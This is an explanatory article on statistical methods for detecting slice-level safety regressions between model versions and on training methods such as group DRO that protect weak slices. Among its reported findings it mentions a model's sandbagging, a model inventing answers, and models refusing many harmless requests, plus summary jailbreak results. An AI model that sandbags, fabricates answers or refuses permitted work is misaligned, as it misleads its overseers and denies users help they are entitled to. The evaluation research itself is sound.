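Testers should run both versions on the same prompts and compare the grades prompt by prompt. In the invented upgrade, suppose the low-resource slice has 500 prompts, and the old version gives 50 unsafe replies while the new version gives 70.

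| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 405 | 45 |
| Old version unsafe | 25 | 25 |

Both versions get the same grade on 430 prompts, which therefore don't show which version is safer. The evidence comes from the other 70, of which 45 are newly unsafe and 25 newly safe. If the versions were equally safe, each of these flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how uneven the split is:

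McNemar's statistic = (45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, which means two equally safe versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the regression is statistically significant.

The p-value doesn't show how much worse the slice got. The estimated change is (45 − 25) / 500, or 4 points, and its standard error is:

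√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)² / 500) / 500 = 1.66 points

The 95% interval for the increase is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.66, or about +0.7 to +7.3 points. The true increase could be small, or it could take the unsafe rate from 10% to about 17%.

Someone who knows only the totals, 50 and 70, has to treat them as two separate samples. The interval then runs from about 0 to 8 points, and the regression is just short of statistically significant. If developers published the number of newly unsafe and newly safe replies for each slice, outsiders could run the more sensitive test.

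Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. One of these lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points across about 25,000 questions. The p-value was about 0.00002, so the loss was almost certainly real, but someone who ignored losses below 2 points as a rule of thumb would have missed it.

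With 100 prompts and the same rates, there would be 9 newly unsafe replies and 5 newly safe ones. McNemar's formula is unreliable for so few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips. Here, that calculation gives a p-value of 0.42, and the interval for the change is about −3.3 to +11.3 points. The regression is the same size as before, but the test can no longer distinguish it from chance.

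### Measuring the noise

Testers can run the old version twice to see how many answers flip between right and wrong by chance. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. A few flips are therefore normal, so testers need to check whether most of them go in the same direction.

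In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used the same kind of check in a study of how further training changes the behavior of two small models. On one set of questions, Kaplan compared 40 model variants with themselves. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of them, matching the 5% expected from chance alone.

Repeating each prompt several times reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the difference between separate totals must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the answers lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition gives each prompt an unsafe rate instead of a single grade, so testers need a paired test that accepts rates, such as the one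 Kübler and colleagues provide.

Repeating or translating prompts can't make up for a narrow choice of them, however. If the 500 prompts were 100 English prompts translated into five languages, one badly chosen original could affect five results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tested models in English and five Indian languages, warns that treating translations as independent understates the standard error. Testers can avoid this by resampling whole groups of related prompts when they calculate the interval, as Kaplan did with questions that each had six paraphrases.

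### How many prompts a slice needs

Testers should work out the sample size before the test. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a regression of a given size at the 5% threshold. This requires the regression to be at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives an approximate formula:

number of prompts = 7.84 × flip rate / (change)²

Here 7.84 is 2.8 squared, and the flip rate is the share of prompts whose grade changes in either direction. In the example, the flip rate is 70 / 500 = 14% and the change is 4 points, so the slice needs 7.84 × 0.14 / 0.04² ≈ 690 prompts. With 500 prompts, the chance of detecting the regression is about 67%, and with 100 it is about 19%.

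| True change in unsafe rate | Prompts needed if 14% flip | Prompts needed if 5% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 690 | 250 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 980 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 3,900 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many prompts. Testers can't know the flip rate before the new version exists, but they can estimate it from earlier upgrades or a small pilot.

Many published safety tests are too small to detect a moderate regression. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench and calculated that a test of this size could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. One model refused 87% of these requests before it was trained on correct medical advice and 79% afterward. The share it complied with rose by more than half, but the 8-point change was too small to distinguish from chance.

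Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that rarely flip. They ran a model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these cut the test nearly in half but kept most of the flips that two compressed copies of the model produced. The method is riskier when a new version has different training, because the new version could fail on prompts that the old one always answered safely. This happened with the teenage categories that got worse in October 2026 after strong results in August.

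### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

A nonsignificant result can mean that the versions are equally safe or that the test was too small to detect a difference. In the invented upgrade, a developer who tested 100 prompts could truthfully report no statistically significant difference in low-resource languages. If only a significant regression blocks a release, a developer can make approval more likely by testing less.

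A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin. The version passes only if the data rule this out. In the procedure described in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), the evaluator chooses the margin before the test, calculates the 95% interval for the difference, and checks that the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. For an unsafe rate, the top of the interval must be below the margin. The table applies a margin of 1 point to four possible results, all with a flip rate of 14%.

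| Prompts | Measured change (95% interval) | Significant regression? | Passes with a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.0 (−3.3 to +11.3) | No | No |
| 500 | +4.0 (+0.7 to +7.3) | Yes | No |
| 11,000 | 0.0 (−0.7 to +0.7) | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | +0.5 (+0.1 to +0.9) | Yes | Yes |

The upgrade fails with either 100 or 500 prompts, so the developer gains nothing by running the smaller test. The interval for 500 prompts starts at 0.7, so the loss could be 1 point or less, but the developer has to show that it is. In the last row, the slice is almost certainly a little worse, but by an amount the margin allows.

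*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how often two rules would release an update that lowers a score by 0.20, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks updates only when harm is detected would release this one about 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

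Medical researchers have long used non-inferiority tests for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial's margin was 8 points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 1 point.

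A developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they could choose one that the new version meets. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was as good as the original. None had declared a margin in advance, and 10 gave no number, only words such as "negligible".

A smaller margin requires a larger test. The sample sizes in the earlier table also apply here, so if 14% of grades flip, a test with a 1-point margin needs about 11,000 prompts to give a truly unchanged version an 80% chance of passing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that 2 points was the smallest margin its data could support in a paired comparison, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes are especially serious. A developer who needs that smaller margin needs more prompts, since widening the margin to suit the test would mean accepting more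 harm just because it is hard to measure.

A pass also applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then tested whether it sought more resources or influence than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior differed by only 1.2 points from its behavior after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often.

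### Small losses that add up

A version that passes with a 1-point margin may still be slightly worse. If each release only has to be non-inferior to the one before, five releases could make a slice almost 5 points less safe. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated successive updates to diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points for acceptable losses. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse at either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients and 1.25 points better at the other, with the losses alternating between the two. When the policy compared each version only with the last one approved, the software ended up worse than the original on both.

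Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but it would also let a developer undo later improvements. This policy performed poorly in a second simulation, where proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

### When a group is too small to test

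For some groups, the available data can't support any useful conclusion. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) compared an older method with a new model that predicts when patients will develop a disease. They scored each on how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new model scored higher in every group they listed except American Indian or Alaska Native patients, for whom it scored 0.787 and the older method 0.810.

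The 95% interval for that difference was −0.209 to +0.171. Even if the older method's score were exactly right, MOTOR's true score could be anywhere from 0.60, not far above guessing, to 0.98, nearly perfect. For women, a much larger group, the interval was much narrower, from +0.049 to +0.067.

Steinberg and colleagues correctly write that the difference for the small group is within the margin of error, but the margin is so wide that a disastrous loss would also be within it. Their model card is more informative, because there they acknowledge that they had few American Indian and Native Hawaiian patients and could not validate the model well for them. A chatbot developer in this position can often write more prompts, which is much easier than finding more patients.

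### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

The slice with the highest measured unsafe rate ranks worst partly by chance. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 5% in each of 20 slices, and testers use 200 different prompts for each slice. On average, the highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be nearly 6 points, even though the slices are equally safe.

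The size of this error depends on the number of prompts and slices in the test. With 2,000 prompts per slice, the highest rate would average about 5.9%. A developer who enlarged the test between versions could therefore report that the worst slice had improved from 8% to 5.9%, even if the model had not changed. Adding slices raises the average highest rate, because at least one slice is more likely to have a high rate by chance.

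The same problem affects regressions. If two equally safe versions differ on 10% of prompts, the largest apparent increase among 20 slices of 200 prompts will average about 4 points. Such an estimate shrank in Kaplan's study. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior, and one that Kaplan chose to study further had dropped by about 18 points. On new questions, the drop was 12 points, which was still clearly significant.

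Besides retesting on fresh prompts, testers can allow for the search in the original data. Kübler and colleagues do this with a "max drop" test, which works by simulation:

1. For each slice, divide the difference between newly unsafe and newly safe replies by the square root of their sum. The low-resource slice gets (45 − 25) / √70 = 2.39.
2. Note the highest value among the slices.
3. Toss a virtual coin for every flip in every slice, as if the versions were equally safe, and note the highest value again.
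4. Repeat the coin tosses thousands of times and count how often the simulated maximum is at least as high as the real one.

If the low-resource slice had the largest drop among four slices with 70 flips each, the p-value would be about 0.05. If it had the largest drop among 20 such slices, the p-value would be about 0.2, so the same split of 45 and 25 flips would be much weaker evidence of a regression.

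### Correcting for many tests

A developer usually needs to know about every slice that got worse, not just the worst one. The chance of at least one false alarm rises from 34% with eight independent tests to 64% with 20. Two common corrections reduce this risk.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with its own threshold, and stops at the first one that misses. With 20 slices, the smallest p-value has to be at or below 5% / 20 = 0.25%, the next at or below 5% / 19, and so on. If the low-resource slice's p-value of about 1.7% were the smallest of the 20, the slice would not count as a regression.

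The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. With 20 slices and a 10% limit, the thresholds are 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the next, then 1.5%, 2% and so on. The method finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. It would flag the low-resource slice if at least three other slices had smaller p-values.

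Correcting for multiple comparisons can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction. The result also depends on which tests researchers group together for the correction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* applies Holm's method to sets of 24 tests, while *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 408 comparisons at once.

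Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but causes more missed regressions. With 500 prompts, an uncorrected test has about a 67% chance of detecting the loss in low-resource languages. At Holm's strictest threshold for 20 slices, this falls to about 26%. A strict correction often protects against the less serious error, because a missed regression in a safety test can hurt people, whereas a false alarm usually means the developer has to retest.

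*Certifying Model Upgrades* points out that if only a statistically significant regression can block a release, correcting for multiple comparisons also makes approval easier. A developer could even add irrelevant slices to raise the standard of proof for the important ones.

Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem if every slice has to pass its own test. No correction is necessary, because a version with a slice that has become too unsafe can pass only if that slice passes its own test by luck. However, good versions often fail. If each of 20 unchanged slices has an independent 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. Raising each slice's chance to 99% takes about 2.3 times as many prompts and raises the overall chance to 82%.

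### Borrowing information from other slices

Partial pooling is another way to deal with noisy estimates from small slices. It moves each slice's estimate toward the average of all the slices, and it moves small slices the most because their own data are the least reliable:

pooled estimate = *w* × slice's own change + (1 − *w*) × average change

The weight *w* is the variance of the true changes across slices divided by the sum of that variance and the slice's squared standard error. Suppose a developer tests many languages and the unsafe rate falls by 1 point on average. The true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points across languages, and one language has a measured rise of 4 points.

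| Prompts in the language | Standard error | Weight on its own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.66 points | 0.59 | +2.0 points |
| 100 | 3.72 points | 0.22 | +0.1 points |

Across many slices, pooled estimates tend to be closer to the truth than raw ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that estimates vary more in small groups and that Bayesian models, which can pool information across groups, may measure fairness more accurately. But it cautions that these models don't allow the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval.

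Pooling can hide a real loss of safety in a small group. With 100 prompts, pooling lowers the estimate for the language from +4 points to almost zero, mainly because other languages improved. Their results are a poor guide if this language differs from them for a reason, such as a script that the new version handles badly. The pooled estimate is also still uncertain, with a 95% range of about −3.3 to +3.6 points, so the slice would not pass with a 1-point margin. A developer who uses pooling should also publish the raw rates and the ranges.

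### Testing a change in the gap

Showing that an update narrowed the gap between two groups is harder than testing a single slice, because random errors make gaps look larger than they are. If two groups have the same true rate, their measured rates will still differ a little, and the size of that difference can never be negative, so the errors don't cancel out.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies how this affects comparisons between an updated model and the original. In one example, the original has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. The audit uses 500 observations from one group and 2,000 from the other in each of ten periods.

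The original model's true gap is zero, so the audit overstates it by 1.99 points on average, while it overstates the updated model's gap by only 0.04. The measured increase therefore averages 3.05 points instead of 5. With 25 and 100 observations, it averages 0.86 points. Averaging over more periods narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't correct the error, because each period has the same bias.

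In simulations of this example with the larger groups, a standard 95% interval contained the true increase in only 12% of 2,000 audits. Even so, 58% of the audits correctly showed that the gap had grown by more than 0.5 points, because the interval was too low but still above that margin.

Ceross and Zhu also compared ways of calculating the interval. Both of their main methods use the bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times and recalculates the result each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of these results. The basic method reflects that range around the original estimate, which shifts the interval without changing its width.

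The table shows results from 2,000 simulated audits of 20 update histories, with 1,250 observations per period. The gap here is in the true-positive rate (the share of real cases that a model catches), and the margin is again 0.5 points.

| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
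| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method produced conclusions far more often than the percentile method, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% of the percentile method's. Thirteen of the basic method's 43 errors were false reports that the gap had shrunk. Neither method was better in every setting, so a developer should choose one before the audit and justify the choice for the kind of data involved.

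These simulations used simple statistical models with two groups, so their error rates may not apply to language models. But the upward bias in small gaps comes from arithmetic and would affect any model.

Even a correct measurement of the gap between groups can mislead, because the gap can shrink when the better-off group gets worse. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the gap. In their example with US census data on employment, updating the model reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. But the false-positive rate for Black people worsened, rising by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted the records to reflect the population, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead.

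### Certifying some slices and flagging others

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and flagging a group for which it performs badly. They require stronger evidence for certifying, because wrongly declaring a group safe does more harm than a false alarm.

For certificates, the method limits the chance that even one is wrong, however many groups are tested. For flags, it limits only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. An audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, applied the flagging method to records of 6,781 people. It looked for groups whose false-positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of people under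 25, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

The method works with almost any performance measure. To compare two versions, testers could score each prompt +1, −1 or 0, as in a Slice Finder search. They could then certify the slices where the average increase is below the margin and flag those where it is above zero.

Certification needs a lot of data. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès' method certified 14.5% of the groups that should have been certified when the whole sample had 100 observations, and 70.9% when it had 1,600. Many small slices will therefore get neither a certificate nor a flag, and a release rule needs to cover that case.

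## Why upgrades harm some slices and how training can protect them

When testers confirm that a slice got worse, the developer has to find out why before choosing a repair. More safety examples in Amharic won't help if the problem is a grader that misreads Amharic. Researchers have identified several likely causes, but most of their evidence comes from comparing different models or datasets. Few developers publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace a regression in a released model to its cause.

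### Small groups have little weight in training

Ordinary training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the average loss. The loss measures how far a response is from the one the developer wants. Suppose the training examples for the invented upgrade have the same mix of groups as its users, and treat the unsafe rate as the loss. Eliminating every unsafe response to minors would then lower the average by 0.08 percentage points, the same as lowering the rate for English-speaking adults from 2% to 1.9%.

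An experiment with conflicting user preferences shows how strong this effect can be. Many developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. The chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trained a single reward model on two groups of users with conflicting preferences, simulated by GPT-4, and varied the groups' sizes. The last column of the table, calculated separately, is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

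| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the weighted average is almost the same as with equal groups, but accuracy for the minority falls to 42%, which is worse than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how poorly a single reward model serves a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

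This is an extreme case because the two groups wanted different things. By contrast, people who write in Amharic and people who write in English need much the same protection, so safety training for one group can also help the other.

### Extra data can help one group and hurt another

A new version often has more training data than the old one, but more data doesn't always improve a model. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding data from new sources can lower overall accuracy and worsen results for the worst-performing subgroup. They studied models that predict deaths in US intensive care units. In one case, a hospital had used all its own training data and could add records from any of 11 other hospitals, but none was guaranteed to help.

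Shen and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of extra data. More examples usually make a model more accurate, but records from another hospital make the training set less representative of the patients the model will serve. Something similar could happen with languages. Suppose a developer has 1,000 safety conversations written by Amharic speakers and adds 9,000 translated from English. The model may get better at recognizing American scenarios in Amharic and worse at recognizing what Amharic speakers ask. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a sample from each new source resembles the target data before training on all of it.

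Safety data is also uneven across types of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a copy given extra safety training. The training made the model much harder to attack on harassment, misinformation and general harm, but little or no harder in some other categories. After the training, eliciting harassment took about five times as much compute as eliciting help with cybercrime. This is probably because safety datasets cover some categories more than three times as heavily as others.

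The same unevenness appears among the targets of hate speech. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 43,961 disguised prompts meant to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters resisted 2% of the English attacks, and one with 32 billion resisted 16%. The larger model's rate was 31% for attacks on Black people, but only 7% for those on people with mental disabilities and 8% for those on people with physical disabilities.

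The small model's rates were all close to 2%, so each of these groups gained protection and the gap between them widened. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters resisted 36% of attacks. Brito and colleagues blame safety training that teaches models to recognize attacks on particular groups instead of hate speech in general.

### Safety training is concentrated in English

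In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested how well safety in English carries over to other languages. They translated 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages and adapted some versions to name local groups, places or events. The table shows how often six open models complied with these requests and how often they refused similar but harmless ones.

| Model | Complied, English originals | Complied, translated | Complied, localized | Refused harmless requests |
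|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Apertus-8B (September 2025) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo refused every original request but complied with about one in seven translations, which fits the usual account that English-centered training leaves models less safe in other languages. That account doesn't hold for every model, since Llama and Gemma did worst in English. The translated prompts also contained new harmful terms, so some of the differences may come from the wording rather than the language.

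Apertus compares an older version with a newer one. The newer version complied with harmful requests less often in every column, but it refused 25.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.2%. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed this increase. The true increase may be smaller, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless.

### Looser refusals and cheaper copies

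A developer that wants a more helpful model may train it to refuse less, which can let through more harmful replies in sensitive categories. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant generally refused fewer requests for sexualized text. OpenAI's tests suggested that the change did not affect other prohibited sexual content or content involving minors. OpenAI added safeguards outside the model for adults and relied on existing ones for users it knew to be minors.

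This case shows the pattern but not its cause, because OpenAI did not explain what in the training led to the change. Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer GPT and Claude models. But a model can refuse fewer requests without being less safe. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless ones while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

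Compression is another possible cause. It makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing each parameter less precisely, and it could do more damage to abilities learned from few examples. An overall loss of accuracy, like the one Kübler and colleagues measured in a compressed Llama model, doesn't show whether the damage was even or concentrated in a few topics. A compressed copy therefore needs the same slice tests as a newly trained version.

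### Tracing a regression to its cause

The most direct way to start is to read the failures. OpenAI did this for several of GPT-5.2's disappointing results and found different explanations.

| Result that OpenAI examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant resisted known jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant | Some grader errors, and an apparent regression on illicit content |
| Failures on self-harm prompts with images | Grader errors, with the model meeting OpenAI's launch requirements |
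| GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers about missing images more often | Partly prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer" |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning gave fewer signs of deliberate underperformance | Apparently a genuine loss |

The right fix depends on the cause. Grader errors require a better grader, and illicit content requires more safety training. The invented answers come from a conflict between two instructions, to follow the user's format and to admit when information is missing, so the developer has to teach the model which takes priority. Testers could check this explanation by running the same prompts without the format requirement. If the model still invented answers, there would have to be another cause.

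Testers can miss a real regression if they check only the new version's failures for grader errors. In the test of 500 low-resource prompts, the old version had 50 replies marked unsafe and the new one had 70. Suppose the grader was wrong about 30% of these replies for each version. The correct counts are then 35 and 49, so the new version is still worse. If testers correct only the new version's count, they compare 50 with 49 and conclude that nothing is wrong. They should inspect both versions' failures, preferably without knowing which version wrote each reply.

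### Training for the worst group

If a group did badly because it had too little weight, the developer can change what training tries to achieve. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the highest loss across a set of possible data distributions. In group DRO, the distributions are all the possible mixes of a list of known groups, and the worst mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The two objectives, in which θ stands for the model's parameters, are:

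ordinary training: choose θ to minimize the average loss over all examples

group DRO: choose θ to minimize the highest of the groups' average losses

Training only on the currently worst group would be unstable, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Sagawa and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that shifts attention gradually. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm repeats four steps:

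1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss on the example), so that a higher loss raises the weight more.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, making a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.

The table shows the effect on the invented upgrade, using the new unsafe rates in place of the losses. For simplicity, it updates all four groups at once. They start with equal weights of 0.25, and the step size is 10.

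| Slice | Loss | exp(10 × loss) | Weight after one step | Weight after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 0.02 | 1.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Adults in other widely used languages | 0.04 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Adults in low-resource languages | 0.14 | 4.06 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Users under 18 | 0.08 | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Low-resource languages make up 4% of use, but after one step they have 45% of the weight. The second step uses the same losses as the first. As training lowers the loss for low-resource languages, their weight grows more slowly and other groups can catch up.

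Group DRO protects the worst group, but it doesn't prevent regressions in other groups. In the earlier variation where the new version is less safe only for minors, the worst slice still improves, so the new version is better than the old one under the group DRO objective.

A developer that wants to prevent regressions could use each group's new loss minus its old loss instead. In the invented upgrade, the four groups' differences are −0.02, −0.02, +0.04 and +0.03. Starting from equal weights, one step gives new weights of about 0.18, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.30. Minors now get almost as much weight as adults who use low-resource languages, because their losses grew by similar amounts.

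### Results and costs of group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in 2019 on three tasks where a model could rely on a misleading clue. Waterbirds has photographs of water birds and land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and few of its blond celebrities are men. MultiNLI asks whether two sentences agree, and words like "never" often appear when they don't. The smallest group in Waterbirds, water birds shown on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

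At first, group DRO hardly helped on two of the three tasks. The models were large enough to memorize their training data, so the loss was close to zero for every group, and group DRO had almost no differences in loss to use when weighting the groups. On CelebA, an ordinary model was right on 99.9% of the worst group's training examples but only 41.1% of its test examples, the same test accuracy as a model trained with group DRO.

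It worked much better with strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. The researchers regularized the models by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. Upweighting, a simpler alternative, samples every group equally often. The next table compares the best models from each method.

| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary / upweighting / DRO | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary / upweighting / DRO |
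|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 95.1% / 93.5% | 63.7% / 88.0% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 92.9% / 92.9% | 47.8% / 83.3% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 81.2% / 81.4% | 66.4% / 64.8% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting, which samples all groups equally, achieved most of that gain on the two image tasks but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Equal sampling corrects for a group's size but not its difficulty, whereas group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

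Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test results. Sagawa and colleagues accounted for this by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant the developer tunes. The addition is ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

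These were image classifiers and an early language model, so the percentages don't predict what would happen with a current chatbot. But if a developer has only a few hundred safety examples in a language, a large model may still memorize them without becoming safer on new prompts in that language.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but developers often don't know a user's age or dialect. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a form of DRO that aims for fairness without demographic labels. A related approach minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen fraction of examples, those with the highest losses. Developers can also use CVaR as a rule for deciding whether to release a model.

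If the share is 1%, any group that makes up at least 1% of the examples has an average loss no higher than the CVaR, even if nobody knows the group exists. Reducing the CVaR therefore lowers the upper limit on such a group's average loss.

Training that focuses on the 1% of examples with the highest losses can fail when some labels are wrong. Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 come from minors, and annotators have mislabelled another 1,000. A good model tends to predict the correct labels, so it has high losses on the mislabelled examples, and these could fill the whole 1%. Training would then teach the model the annotators' mistakes and put no extra weight on the examples from minors.

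Group DRO is less sensitive to scattered errors because it averages the losses within each group. But if annotators make more mistakes in one language, that language's loss will stay high and Group DRO will keep giving it more weight, however well the model behaves. Checking a sample of labels in the group with the most weight takes little work and helps guard against this.

### Robust training on human preferences

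Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted group DRO to language models. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. In safety training, the preferred reply would be a safe one and the rejected reply an unsafe one. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(*β* × (change in log-probability of preferred reply − change in log-probability of rejected reply))

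Each change is relative to the model before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting behavior. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of these losses, while the group version minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The group version draws examples in proportion to group size, then divides each loss by the group's share of the data. A group with 1% of the data therefore appears in 1% of the steps, but its loss is multiplied by 100 each time.

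Ramesh and colleagues tested this approach on Google's Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of the DPO loss. Compared with ordinary training, the country with the worst results had a lower loss and higher accuracy, and the countries' losses were closer together. The weights rose for the two countries on which the model had done worst from the start. The researchers expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and they warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

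In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues give each group its own reward model. In each round, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to do better for it. If the groups are unknown, the method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats.

They compared this with a single reward model trained on a 10-to-1 mix, using three pairs of groups. Judged by the minority's preferences, the chatbot's replies beat the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time, compared with about 45% to 46% under the single reward model. The majority's results were also slightly better. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so any one difference could be due to chance, but the minority's win rate rose by about 10 points or more in all three pairs.

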